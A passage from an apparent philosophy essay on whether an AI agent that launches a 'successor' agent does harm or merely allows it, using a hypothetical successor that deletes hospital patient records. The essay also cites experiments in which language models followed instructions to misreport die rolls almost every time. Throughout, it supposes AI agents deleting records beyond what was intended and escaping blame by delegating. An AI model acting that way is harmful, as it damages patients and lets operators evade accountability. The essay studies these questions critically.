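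This judgement doesn't seem to depend on the leader sharing in what her colleague does by acting together with him, because the same judgement seems right in a case without joint action. Blomberg's *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* describes a man called Stringer who wants Mouzone dead. Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, though Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, expecting that this will very probably get Mouzone killed. Omar freely decides to act on his desire for revenge, without being overwhelmed by it, and shoots Mouzone.

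In a second case, Stringer shoots Mouzone himself. Blomberg sets the probability of success at 0.8 in both cases and argues that Stringer is fully blameworthy for the killing in each. Stringer directly controls only his own decision or a movement of his body, whether he moves his lips or his trigger finger. He is to blame for the killing in the second case because he intended and foresaw that moving his finger would cause it, and it did so in the way he expected. The same is true of what he said to Omar.

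Omar is also fully to blame. If Blomberg is right, one person's blame need not reduce another's, so a successor could be fully responsible for deleting the records without making the builder any less responsible.

Blomberg's argument is about responsibility, and he does not claim that Stringer killed Mouzone. Perhaps only Omar did. But Foot's category of doing harm covers more than killing, as her remark about the hired killing shows. Mouzone was in no danger from Omar until Stringer spoke, so Stringer didn't let him die of something that was already happening to him. Of Foot's four relations, initiating is by far the closest to what Stringer did.

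Several philosophers think that responsibility for someone else's free action requires more than causing it on purpose. Blomberg reports that David Atenasio requires the first person to have authorised the second to act on their behalf. Eric Wiland requires joint agency in which the second person takes direction from the first. Neither condition holds between Stringer and Omar, but both usually hold, or nearly hold, between a builder and a successor that carries out its instructions. These stricter views therefore do little to clear most builders of responsibility.

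### Designing the one who decides

Stringer influenced Omar but did not make him. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), the philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a case in which the planner does make the person who acts. Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. She wants a particular event to occur in thirty years, so she uses her knowledge of the universe to assemble a zygote, a fertilised egg, that will grow into a man called Ernie who brings the event about. She never interferes again. Ernie grows up sane and thoughtful. Thirty years later, he considers his options and does what Diana planned because he judges it best.

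Mele's case belongs to a debate about free will. Some philosophers think that neither Ernie nor anyone else in a deterministic universe can act freely, while others accept that he is free. But whether Ernie is free doesn't settle Diana's part in what he does. If the event she planned is the murder of an innocent man, she is not a bystander, because she placed every atom so that the man would die. This is true even if Ernie acts freely and deserves all the blame a murderer can deserve.

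A builder can often predict a successor's behaviour much better than a parent can predict a child's, though no real builder can do it as well as Diana predicts Ernie's. The builder might run the successor a thousand times on a copy of the hospital's storage and find that the successor deletes the patients' records in 990 runs. Launching it would then be more likely to destroy the records than Stringer's gun was to kill Mouzone. The builder could also try many versions and launch whichever deletes the records most reliably. Selecting a successor this way is a form of design, even if the builder never writes an instruction to delete anything.

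Ordinary parents also create agents who sometimes do terrible things, but nobody thinks the parents thereby do those things. Part of the difference is foresight, since parents can be nearly certain that a child will hurt somebody someday but rarely know whom or how.

Foresight can't be the whole explanation, since people can do harm without knowing it. And suppose an infallible fortune-teller told a couple that their future daughter would rob a bank at forty. If they had her anyway, it would still be odd to say that they had robbed the bank. They might deserve criticism for going ahead, but they did nothing to make her a robber in particular.

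The specificity of the design seems to matter more, meaning how much of the decision the first agent's behaviour explains. The parents' behaviour explains why the daughter exists, but not why she chose robbery. If a chemistry teacher's pupil poisons his uncle, the teaching explains how the pupil knew what to use, but not why he wanted his uncle dead. Stringer's behaviour, by contrast, explains why Omar went after Mouzone, and Diana's explains everything about Ernie's choice. A father who brought up his son from infancy to murder a particular rival would be much closer to Diana than to other parents.

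Control after the launch is not essential, since Diana doesn't use any and Stringer cannot call Omar back. Such control matters most when the original design was loose. A builder that keeps correcting its successor's plans contributes to each later decision, even if the successor began with only a vague task. Similarly, a teacher who checks the pupil's calculation of the fatal dose contributes to the poisoning in a way that teaching him chemistry did not.

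The more completely the builder designs the successor's aims, the less the successor's decision looks like the independent start of a new sequence, and the weaker the builder's defence becomes. Blomberg's own conditions for responsibility include having desires that were not acquired through manipulation that bypassed the agent's reasoning. He offers these conditions as sufficient, so an agent that fails one of them might still be responsible. But if the builder installed a desire to delete patients' records, that desire is poor evidence that the decision to delete them was not the builder's doing.

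### From a fixed list to an independent agent

At one extreme, the builder gives the successor a list of 200 files and a command to delete them. The successor makes no decision that matters, so the builder does the harm as plainly as if it had deleted the files itself.

In the next case, the successor has a goal and can choose its methods. The builder tells it to free 50 gigabytes by noon, knowing that only the patients' records take up that much space. The successor may think hard about the order in which to delete them, and may even consider refusing. But the builder has set a goal that can only be met by deleting the records, so this is still a clear case of doing harm.

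The classification is less certain if the builder gives the successor a broad task, such as keeping the storage tidy. After a week, the successor concludes that the records of patients who have not visited for ten years are clutter. The builder explains why the successor was looking for clutter, but not why it put these records in that category. Since the successor was still doing the job it was launched to do, it seems better to say that the builder did harm, perhaps without any fault. A successor that understood exactly what it was destroying, and had a real opportunity to ask first, would make this harder to maintain. (How wrong it is to launch a successor that is not aimed at harm is a separate question.)

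The opposite extreme is a successor that no longer works for the builder. Suppose another hospital takes it over, gives it new instructions and corrects its work for a year. The new managers then tell it to destroy some records that would embarrass them, and it agrees. The builder's launch is still part of the history of this harm, much as a murderer's birth is part of the history of a murder. But the launch explains almost nothing about the decision, and here the first premise looks right. The new managers initiated the harmful sequence, either alone or together with the successor.

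Any exact point on this scale at which doing harm stops would be arbitrary. But unclear cases in the middle do not help a builder whose successor is at the near end, and most successors that an agent launches to complete part of its own task will be there.

### When somebody else launches the successor

A builder might write a program that can delete patients' records and leave it on a hospital's server. If a technician then finds the program, reads the code and runs it to take revenge on the hospital, the law's rule about intervening acts fits very well. The technician's act is free, deliberate and informed, and the technician exploits a situation the builder created but does not act in concert with the builder. The technician therefore does the harm, although the builder supplied the means, like the chemist who made the poison, and so may have been reckless to leave the program there.

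That changes if the builder labels the program "backup tool" and asks the technician to run it. The technician is then an innocent agent, and the builder does harm just as it would if it launched the program itself.

More often, a technician carelessly approves the program without checking for the dangerous line, which they could have found. English courts have often considered a similar case, in which a doctor negligently treats someone whom an attacker has wounded. They regularly hold that the treatment does not break the chain of causation, even though the doctor may be liable for it. By analogy, careless approval does not clear a builder that wrote the program to delete the records, though it gives the patients a complaint against the technician as well.

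The builder might also tell the technician honestly what the program does and recommend running it. An informed technician who agrees makes a free decision, but Omar did too. If the technician deleted the records because of the recommendation, the builder has done much more than supply a tool. An adviser who only answers the technician's question about how the program works can more plausibly claim to have left the decision to the technician.

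### How people judge harm done through others

Psychologists have found that people often judge harm more leniently when somebody else carries it out. Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009), in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, asked 150 people about a company that sells a cancer drug at $3 a pill. In one version, the company raises the price to $9. In the other, it sells the rights to a smaller company, which raises the price to $15. People who read only one version rated how unethical the first company's behaviour was. They gave it 6.85 out of 10 when it raised the price itself, but 5.05 when it sold the rights, although the sale was worse for patients. People who compared the two versions judged the sale more unethical.

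That experiment varied the price as well as the company's method. In two later experiments, the price always rose to $9, and two additional versions made clear what the first company knew or controlled. One group of 518 people each read a single version, and another group of 43 rated all four.

| What the first company did | Rating by people who read one version | Rating by people who read all four |
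|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the rights | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sold the rights, knowing the buyer would raise the price | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Paid another company to sell the drug at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

People who could compare the versions judged a company almost the same whether it raised the price itself or sold the drug to another company knowing that company would raise it. They were more lenient only when the first company's knowledge and control were unclear. People who read a single version were somewhat lenient even towards a company that had hired another to do exactly what it wanted. Paharia and colleagues call this leniency a bias. In another experiment, they reduced it by first asking participants to consider that the company might have sold the drug to avoid bad publicity.

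These ratings support the idea that foresight and control matter to people on reflection. But participants rated how unethical the company was, not whether it had done harm or allowed it. The first company also didn't create the second, whereas a builder does create its successor.

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied punishment with real money. In their main experiment, 144 students in Zurich played in groups of four. Player A could split 20 points fairly (5 each), split them unfairly (9 each for A and B, 1 each for the other two), or leave the choice to B. One of the two disadvantaged players could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the others.

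When A chose the unfair split, A lost an average of 4.27 points. When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, A lost only 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. Players in A's position seem to have anticipated this, since 56 per cent delegated, compared with 17 per cent in a version without punishment.

Another version of the experiment suggests that the chance of B choosing fairly does not fully explain why A was punished less for delegating. In this version, A could delegate only to a computerised die, which had a 40 per cent chance of choosing the unfair split, close to the rate at which B had chosen it in the main experiment. When the die chose the unfair split, A lost 2.98 points, more than twice as much as when B had chosen it. It seems that A could shift most of the punishment only when there was another person to receive it.

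Whether people would treat an AI successor more like B or more like the die remains open, since Bartling and Fischbacher did not test anything in between. A later experiment gives a reason to be wary of such shifts in blame. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl 2013) reports that delegating still reduced a player's punishment, and increased the intermediary's, when the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. If people judged successors the same way, a builder could escape much of the blame by letting its successor choose only which patients' records to delete.

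People can also be less honest when they delegate to a machine. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, report 13 experiments, most of them based on a game in which participants see a die roll in private and earn more money for reporting a higher number. Among the 597 people in the first study, about 95 per cent were honest when they reported the results themselves, and about 75 per cent were honest when they had to write explicit rules telling a machine what to report for each roll. Only about half were honest when they trained the machine by choosing a set of example data, and about 15 per cent when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

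The dial let people get a dishonest result without spelling out the dishonest act. A vague goal appeals for the same reason to anyone who wants the hospital's records gone. But setting the dial to profit in a game where profit means lying is hardly different from telling the machine to lie. The lower rate of honesty is no evidence that the machine originated the lie.

In a further study, Köbis and colleagues gave people's written instructions to human and AI agents. When the instructions called for full cheating, three of the four language models tested complied 98 per cent of the time, and the fourth 79 per cent. Across this game and a similar one about tax, human agents complied with only about 25 to 40 per cent of such instructions, even though refusing cost them money. All four models are old, so current ones may comply at different rates.

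This contrast bears on the second premise of the builder's defence. Someone who gives a dishonest order to a person faces a real chance of refusal. If they give it to an agent that almost always complies, they can be nearly as sure of the result as if they had acted alone. The agent may still be making a decision, since a loyal human accomplice might be equally predictable, but its predictability makes it difficult for the person giving the order to say that the outcome was up to somebody else.

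Köbis and colleagues also tried to make the models refuse. A general reminder about fairness and integrity helped less than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. The ban worked best when the researchers added it to the end of the user's instructions. A builder usually writes its successor's instructions, so it can choose whether to include such a ban.

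## A successor that only lacks the rule, and the risk of harm

Suppose the hospital's builder follows the rule "do not delete patient records" and launches a successor to keep the storage less than 80 per cent full. The builder doesn't aim the successor at the records and has no use for their deletion. But it leaves its own rule out of the successor's instructions, and a month later the successor deletes the records of 200 patients to make room. Someone could defend the builder by saying it only failed to add a line of text.

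### The missing line

Foot's account gives this defence little support. Taken alone, leaving out the rule looks like forbearing to prevent harm rather than enabling it, because the builder removed no barrier. But the builder also started the program, and that is enough to count as doing harm. Similarly, a driver who hits a cyclist because he hasn't switched on his headlights has done harm, even though leaving them off was an omission.

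Quinn's account reaches the same conclusion less directly. He asks which of the builder's contributions to the harm is the most direct. The builder launched the successor and left out the rule, and neither choice explains the other. Neither is therefore more direct, so the launch has to be part of the explanation of the harm. Since the launch is an action, it seems fair to say that the builder did harm.

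On Woollard's account, the chain of substantial facts from the launch to the deletion doesn't include the missing rule, so it doesn't matter that the missing rule is a negative fact.

The omission matters more when somebody else launches the successor. Suppose a technician writes and starts the program, which reads its rules from a file that the builder maintains, and the builder leaves the file empty. The builder's only link to the harm is something it didn't do, so Foot would say that it merely allowed the harm. Quinn would agree, unless the builder controlled the program and wanted it to keep running for some purpose of the builder's own.

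Woollard's answer depends on what people at the hospital assume. If everyone assumes that any agent with access to the storage has the rule, leaving the file empty is like the actor staying at home, and the builder does harm. If agents there often run without such rules and the staff check their work, the builder merely allows harm.

This makes the verdict vary from one hospital to the next, and it is open to Blair's objection that expectations can wear away. One remedy is to ask what people are entitled to expect rather than what they would predict. A patient may predict that a tired nurse will forget to wash her hands and still be entitled to expect her to wash them. If the hospital required every agent to carry the rule, leaving it out would then count as doing harm, no matter how many builders ignored the policy. The policy might also give patients a claim to the rule's protection, which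 is another of Woollard's grounds for counting a missing barrier as part of the sequence.

Now suppose the file came with the rule already in it, and the builder deleted it before the technician started the program. Only Quinn's verdict changes, because the builder's contribution is now an action. For Foot, the builder has removed a barrier to a sequence that somebody else will start. The technician runs the same program with the same empty file either way, so it is hard to believe that Quinn has found the morally important difference here.

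### Harm that nobody can foresee

In these cases the successor has already deleted the records. But when the builder decides whether to launch it, the loss is only a possibility, so the doctrine of doing and allowing needs to cover possible harms too. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that if the doctrine covers possible harms, it forbids almost everything.

MacAskill and Mogensen's example is a drive to the supermarket. The drive slightly delays other traffic, and some of the people it delays will conceive a child that day. A difference of milliseconds can change which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, and so which person comes to exist. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an action has probably altered a conception if it affects the timing of 700,000 people's days. A single drive may affect fewer, but it still creates a significant risk of altering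 a conception. The new person and their descendants will then delay other people. Some of them will cause fatal car crashes that would not otherwise have happened, while others will prevent crashes that would have.

The prevented deaths don't seem to cancel out the deaths caused. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a sealed box containing a pair of enchanted dice. Anyone who shakes the box gets a dollar. A roll below the average saves a life, but any other roll kills someone. People who believe in constraints on doing harm should refuse to shake the box, and everyday life seems to offer much the same gamble. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

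1. Almost any action will cause some serious harms and prevent others, and nobody can foresee which.
2. Harms are just as likely to occur if a person sits still, but that person will merely have allowed them.
3. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it.
4. They are also stronger than the reasons to benefit people, so the benefits of acting don't make up for the harms.
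5. The distant effects of an action matter far more than the effects anyone can foresee.
6. So people should do as little as possible.

MacAskill and Mogensen regard the conclusion as absurd and use it to challenge the doctrine. To avoid it, they favour accepting that people must devote their lives to improving the very long-term future, since only that would do enough good to outweigh the distant harms.

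The argument applies easily to building agents. A successor may take thousands of actions, and one message from it could keep a nurse at work for an extra minute. But the builder would also delay somebody if it did the job itself. If the argument is sound, it rules out nearly everything the builder could do, so it gives no special reason against building a successor.

Shutting down might not keep the builder from doing harm either. If a hospital relies on an agent to pass on test results and the agent shuts down, Woollard could treat it like the absent actor. MacAskill and Mogensen acknowledge that staying still can sometimes count as doing harm, but they reply that the doctrine would then demand something almost as unappealing as paralysis, such as never planning anything.

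Quinn suggested an exemption for harms that come about through other people's choices, when they are "more directly traceable to the wrongful agency of persons more immediately concerned". MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the case of an arms trader who can sell weapons to a dictator, knowing that the dictator will use them to murder civilians and will buy them elsewhere if the trader refuses. They think the doctrine explains why the trader should refuse, but only if people can do harm through somebody else's free actions.

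Woollard's test suggests another escape, because over centuries a chain of events is almost certain to pass through some negative fact that breaks it. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with a magician's box that contains millions of hidden mechanisms. The magician knows only that if someone presses the button on top, a person in the front row will die. Whoever presses the button clearly kills that person, although nobody can say whether each link in the chain is substantial. Likewise, the fact that nobody can trace a successor's reasoning is no evidence that the builder who launched it merely allowed the resulting harm.

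### Does the launch raise anyone's risk?

Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, offers a reply based on each person's prior risk rather than on the structure of the causal chain. Prior risk is the chance of harm a person faces before anyone knows how things will turn out. Unruh suggests that if an action doesn't increase anybody's prior risk, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against merely allowing it.

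Her doctoral thesis, *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (2020), illustrates the idea with a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge. If Ann puts the rock there, she endangers drivers who were safe from it. Now suppose Ann instead swaps a rock already on the rail for an identical one that is just as likely to fall, though probably at a different moment. If her rock falls and hits a car, Ann has done harm to a driver whom the old rock might have missed. But before either rock could fall, the swap made no driver's position worse.

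Unruh thinks a trip to the supermarket is like swapping the rocks, because for any particular person living 200 years from now, the trip is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. If so, the third step of the paralysis argument fails for these distant harms, and people can go on with ordinary life without having to make every action benefit future people.

This reply also covers the distant effects of launching a successor, because nobody has any reason to think that the launch makes a given person more likely to die in a car crash in 2226. But the reply doesn't excuse the risk to the hospital's patients. If the successor has a 2 per cent chance of deleting records that were otherwise safe, the launch raises those patients' risk from zero to 2 per cent, and the doctrine applies fully.

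The result is different if the hospital was going to run another company's storage program that night, with the same chance of deleting the same records. A builder that launches its own successor instead only replaces one risk with an equal one. This seems right when the other program is already scheduled, but the same reasoning could easily become the excuse that somebody else would have done it anyway. The arms trader could offer that excuse, since the civilians face the same danger whoever sells the weapons.

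Unruh discusses a similar case in which someone else will shoot the victim if the agent doesn't. She suggests that we condemn the shooting partly because we can never be sure that the victim would have died anyway. This is a good reason to distrust such excuses in practice, but we seem to condemn the shooting even in a story where the victim would certainly have died. Perhaps the trader's real fault is helping a murderer carry out his plan. A builder whose successor might delete records by accident isn't helping anyone carry out such a plan.

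### An ambulance that will not stop

MacAskill and Mogensen also use a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm to argue against views that rely on prior risk. A community is considering buying an ambulance with an on-board AI. If someone is in the road and a greater number of patients on board would die if the ambulance stopped, the AI will make it impossible to stop. Everyone in the community is equally likely to need the ambulance or to be in its way, so buying it improves everyone's chances of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen still think the community is not permitted to use it.

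The ambulance resembles a successor without the rule because it lacks the constraint that would require a human driver to stop for the person in the road. One explanation of why the purchase is wrong is that the machine replaces a human driver, so it should be bound by the same constraints. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this explanation. They imagine a world where the law requires every vehicle to drive itself, so that the AI replaces no human driver, and they find the purchase just as objectionable. If they are right, a builder can't excuse leaving out the rule on the grounds that the successor does a job the builder would never have done itself.

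Unruh agrees that the community must not buy the ambulance, and explains this by counting different kinds of harm separately. The ambulance makes people less likely to die for lack of treatment but more likely to be run over. She thinks the second risk triggers the constraint against doing harm even though the overall risk falls. But the community may buy another ordinary ambulance if it also trains its drivers well enough to offset the additional accidents, because nobody faces a greater risk of an accident.

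Deciding which harms are of the same kind is difficult. Suppose that without a successor, a full disk has a 6 per cent chance of crashing and destroying a patient's records. The successor would remove that risk but has a 2 per cent chance of deleting the records itself. If the harm is losing one's records, the launch makes every patient safer, and on Unruh's view the builder needs no special justification. If deletion by a program is a different kind of harm from loss in a crash, the builder needs a stronger justification. Unruh treats being run over and dying untreated as different harms, although both end in death. It seems more natural to treat the two ways of losing records as one harm, but her account doesn't specify exactly which harms count as the same kind.

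A builder can often avoid this question by including the rule, if the successor can free enough space from other files. Unruh also thinks that people who know their conduct will eventually harm someone may have to take reasonable precautions. The rule is one line of text, so including it would be a very easy precaution.

### A hundred permitted launches

Unruh accepts that people may take some small risks of doing harm, since otherwise nobody could drive or cook on a gas stove. That is easy to accept if the reason against doing harm is one strong reason among others, but harder if the rule against it is absolute, meaning that no amount of good can justify breaking it.

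An absolute rule against deleting patients' records leaves open how much risk of deleting them an agent may take. If the rule forbids only actions that are certain to delete records, the builder may launch a successor that has a 99 per cent chance of wiping them. If it forbids any risk, the builder may launch almost nothing. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a problem of this form in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), and many others have discussed it since.

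The obvious compromise is a threshold on the risk of each launch, but this can still permit a high total risk. Suppose the builder may launch any successor with less than a 5 per cent chance of deleting records. If it launches 100 successors, each with an independent 2 per cent chance, the rule permits every launch, but the chance of at least one deletion is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

The problem arises long before the hundredth launch. Two launches carry a combined risk of just under 4 per cent, and three carry nearly 6 per cent. A builder would therefore break the rule by starting three successors with a single command, but not by starting them with three separate commands. Whether it breaks an absolute rule shouldn't depend on how a programmer arranges the commands.

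The figure of 87 per cent assumes that the successors fail independently. If all 100 are copies with the same hidden flaw, they may all delete records or all leave them alone. The chance of any deletion is then 2 per cent, but there would be 100 deletions rather than one or a few. In both cases the expected number of deletions is two. A limit on the chance of any deletion would therefore favour the identical copies, even though they are expected to do just as much damage.

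### Rounding the risk

The decision model in Barrington's *Absolutist AI* (2023) avoids this last defect because it measures expected harm. Barrington argues that engineers should train AI systems to obey some absolute constraints, partly as a safeguard in case the systems have acquired the wrong goals. His model gives each possible outcome a "deontic weight", which measures how far the agent upholds or violates its duties. For instance, killing two people has twice the negative weight of killing one.

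The agent first works out the expected deontic weight of each option and rounds it to the nearest multiple of a number that depends on the context. It then chooses the option with the best rounded result. If options tie, it compares their expected value, which includes all their good and bad effects without rounding.

Suppose that in the hospital case one deletion has a weight of −1, and the builder rounds expected weights to the nearest 0.1. A successor with a 2 per cent chance of deletion has an expected weight of −0.02, which rounds to zero. Not launching also has an expected weight of zero, so the builder may launch the successor if the extra space is worth the risk. A successor with a 10 per cent chance of deletion has an expected weight of −0.1, and no amount of extra space can make up for that.

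Rounding the expected weight is better than ignoring all small probabilities, because it accounts for how bad the harm would be. MacAskill and Mogensen make the same point with a button that has a very small chance of killing one person. Someone about to press it should reconsider if they learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people. In Barrington's model, the second risk may still count after rounding even if the first does not.

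Barrington accepts that his model violates a standard principle of rational choice. Ronnie is pointing a revolver with 100 chambers at Amber, and he knows that one chamber is loaded but not which. If it is the first, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If it is any other, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. On Barrington's model, a 1 per cent risk of killing rounds to zero, so Ronnie should pull the trigger to avoid the chance of many deaths. Yet if he knew which chamber was loaded, he should never pull the trigger, because he would either certainly kill Amber or frighten her for nothing.

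Barrington argues that this makes sense for someone with absolute duties, since uncertainty can leave a risk too small to forbid an action while the possible benefit still counts. But it has the unwelcome consequence that a builder who values a launch highly enough has a motive not to test the successor, because testing might show that a launch the model permits while the outcome is uncertain would certainly delete records.

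As it stands, the model doesn't avoid the result of the 100 launches. One command that starts all 100 successors has an expected weight of −2, so the model forbids it. But the weight of each separate launch rounds to zero, so the model permits them one by one. Barrington raises this problem in a footnote, imagining someone who splits an action that is certain to kill into many actions that each carry a small risk. He suggests making the rounding depend on how much risk the agent has already taken, so that it becomes finer after the first action.

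This could work if the builder kept a running total. After two launches the total would be −0.04, which still rounds to zero, but a third would bring it to −0.06, which rounds to −0.1. The builder would therefore have to stop at two. It would also need a reliable record of past launches, including those by earlier sessions and by copies working on the same job. Barrington describes a possible design in which one part of the system proposes actions and another vetoes those that are too risky. If the second part assessed each launch separately, it would let all 100 through.

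But a running total brings back a form of paralysis. Even if each successor had a one in 10,000 chance of deleting records, 500 launches would use up the whole 5 per cent allowance. A builder that launched 20 successors a day would reach the limit in 25 days and could never launch another. The hospital could renew the allowance every year, but a 5 per cent risk each year would mean about a 64 per cent chance of at least one deletion over 20 years. No version of the fix lets the builder keep taking the same small risk forever while keeping the total risk low.

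Unruh's attention to individual victims suggests that it is better to measure the risk to each patient than the risk that anyone is harmed. If the 100 successors all work on the same records, each patient faces an 87 per cent risk, which is plainly too much. If each successor works on a different ward's records, no patient faces more than a 2 per cent risk, and 87 per cent is only the chance that at least one ward loses its records. A surgeon who performs 100 operations, each with a 2 per cent risk of death, will probably lose a patient too, but we don't usually conclude that she should have stopped after the second.

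The hospital could therefore limit the total risk that the builder imposes on each patient. That limit would stop the builder from launching a third successor on the same records but let it launch one for every ward. The limit wouldn't satisfy anyone who wants an absolute rule to prevent all deletions, since on average two of the 100 wards would still lose their records.

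## Whether the distinction carries moral weight for an AI

Even if the hospital's builder did harm when it launched its own successor, and merely allowed harm when it left a technician's program running, the launch may not be harder to justify. Foot's four relations describe how an agent is connected to a harm, and someone could accept all her classifications while denying that they make any moral difference.

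Some philosophers think the distinction between doing and allowing harm makes no moral difference for anyone. A narrower view is that it matters for people but not for machines. We sometimes let people stand by while others come to harm, largely because people have bodies and lives of their own. A storage agent may have nothing comparable to protect.

### Smith and Jones

In Rachels's bathtub example, Smith drowns his young cousin. Jones plans to drown his, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels claims that the cases are otherwise exactly alike and that Smith is no worse than Jones. He concludes that if typical killings are worse than letting die, it must be for some reason other than the difference between killing and letting die.

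Some people think Smith is worse than Jones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if that would bring the child back to life.

Kagan objects to generalising from a single pair of cases. Rachels assumes that a factor that matters anywhere must matter everywhere, as if each factor added a fixed amount to a total. But factors may combine in other ways. If they multiply, for example, changing one makes no difference when another is zero. Other pairs of cases also point the opposite way. Doing harm seems much worse than allowing it in the cases of Bob and the boulder, which are as well matched as the bathtub cases. If one pair could settle the question, these two pairs would give opposite answers.

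Quinn replies that the doctrine is about how much justification an act needs, not how bad the act is when it is unjustified. The police need less justification to enter someone's home than an ordinary citizen does, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Similarly, a builder that out of spite lets another program delete patients' records may act as badly as one that deletes them itself. It doesn't follow that a builder that fails to prevent the deletion because it is busy restoring a failed backup needs as much justification as it would need to delete the records itself.

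### Counting the ways to behave

Bennett argues that the distinction is morally trivial once we see what it is. On his account, an agent is positively relevant to an outcome if most of the ways the agent could have behaved at the time would not have led to it. This roughly means that the agent did it. Otherwise the agent is negatively relevant. Someone who pours salt on a slug is positively relevant to its death, because almost anything else he could have done would have spared it. Someone who fails to move a slug out of the path of a car is negatively relevant, because almost anything else he could have done would also have left it there.

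This fits the hospital's program quite well. Few of the commands the builder could send just before ten o'clock would renew the program's time, and few would cancel it. Renewing therefore counts as positive and failing to cancel as negative, as Foot classifies them. But it is hard to see why the number of alternatives should matter morally, and Bennett thinks it doesn't. He suggests that killing seems worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid. When both are equally easy to avoid and nothing else differs, he sees no moral difference.

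If he is right, the doctrine has very little force for software. Saving a drowning child may mean swimming through dangerous water, while not drowning a child usually takes no effort. But for the builder, sending a command to cancel is about as easy as not sending a command to delete.

However, Bennett's account misclassifies some cases. In one of Quinn's cases, if Henry stays still, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Almost any movement would save Bill, so Bennett has to say that Henry is positively relevant to the death if he stays still, though he seems only to let Bill die. In the reverse case, any movement will trigger a motion detector and kill Bill. Bennett then has to class waving an arm as negatively relevant, though Henry would clearly kill Bill by waving. Quinn adds that Henry may stay still in the first case if he must do so to save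 five other people, but may not move in the second case to save five.

Bennett replies that intuition misleads us here because staying still is so rarely the only way to bring something about. That reply doesn't help with Frances Howard-Snyder's case, in which an assassin, Sassan, shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, stands ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Most of what Sassan could have done would still have ended in Victor's death, so on Bennett's account he is only negatively relevant to it. Bennett answers that Sassan is positively relevant to Victor's dying at that particular moment, but Howard-Snyder changes the case so that Baxter would have killed Victor at the same moment.

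Counting an agent's options is even less reliable with software. If an engineer gave the builder a million new commands, each of which cancelled the program, most of the things the builder could do might stop the deletion. Its inaction would then change from negative to positive, even though its behaviour was the same. Bennett may still be right that ease of avoidance explains part of the ordinary preference for allowing harm over doing it. The doctrine therefore needs a defence that doesn't depend on how hard it is to help.

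### What the victim can claim

Foot and Quinn try to defend the distinction by appealing to the victim's rights. Foot holds that rights against interference are generally stronger than rights to aid, and Quinn tries to explain why.

Quinn considers the man trapped on the narrow road in the rescue story. If others could permissibly drive over him whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, his refusal would count for nothing. Quinn concludes that the man's body would then not really be his, but would seem to belong to "the human community". For it to be his, his say over what happens to it must be able to override the greater needs of others.

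Howard-Snyder replies that other systems of rights would also give people some say, such as one that gave them strong rights over the upper half of their bodies and weak ones over the lower half. Quinn hasn't shown why the strong rights should be rights against being harmed.

Woollard tries to fill this gap with the idea of imposition, which means intruding on what belongs to someone else. A person who does harm imposes causally, because her behaviour intrudes on what belongs to the victim. A requirement to prevent harm imposes normatively, because it makes the agent's body or belongings available for others' use. Woollard thinks people need protection from both. Her laptop would not really be hers if anyone could use it whenever they liked, or if she had to type up strangers' work on it whenever this helped them more than it burdened her. The constraint against doing harm protects people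 from causal imposition, and the permission to allow harm protects them from normative imposition.

The first protection seems to hold even when a machine does the harm, because the victim's body still belongs to the victim. Kamm, in *The Use and Abuse of the Trolley Problem* (2020), points out that machines can violate a victim's moral status just as people can. Defences of the doctrine that rest on this status therefore arguably apply to machines in the same way as to people.

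The constraint against doing harm can't be extended to machines without an argument, since lightning can kill a person without violating any right. Woollard explains that a claim against the lightning itself would be meaningless, and a claim to be shielded from it by other people would give the claimant authority over those people's bodies. Neither problem arises if a society extends the constraint to machines.

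Talbot, Jenkins and Purves think machines aren't agents, so the only moral question about what a machine does is how good or bad the results are. The best world would then be one where machines always produced the best results available. But because of cases like the programmer whose machine kills Agatha, they don't conclude straight away that people should build such machines.

Woollard's case of a driverless car on its way to hospital is a good test of this view. One person dies whether or not the car stops for a trapped pedestrian, so a car programmed only to minimize deaths would have no reason to stop, yet it seems clear that it must. In the long run, people would be afraid to walk near cars that drove on. That is a good reason to make cars stop, but it doesn't seem to be the pedestrian's main complaint against being run over.

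The hospital's patients have the same kind of complaint. If a doctor prescribes penicillin because the successor deleted an allergy warning, the patient's body is harmed, and that body belongs to the patient whether a person or a machine launched the successor. So the launch remains hard to justify, and gaining a little storage space wouldn't be enough. The argument from ownership is weaker if the loss is limited to the hospital's own files.

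### What the agent can claim

Other defences of the distinction start from the agent. Samuel Scheffler (2004) argues that people who hold themselves to moral requirements must already see regulating their own conduct as their task. Regulating their conduct is something they do, so they must take a special responsibility for what they do, as opposed to what they merely let happen.

Scheffler then argues that moral requirements themselves must include some distinction of this kind. If morality required people only to make the best use of every opportunity to affect the world, their agency would count only as an instrument for producing good results. But people who hold one another to requirements also blame one another for breaking them, and whether someone deserves blame doesn't depend on whether blaming them would do any good.

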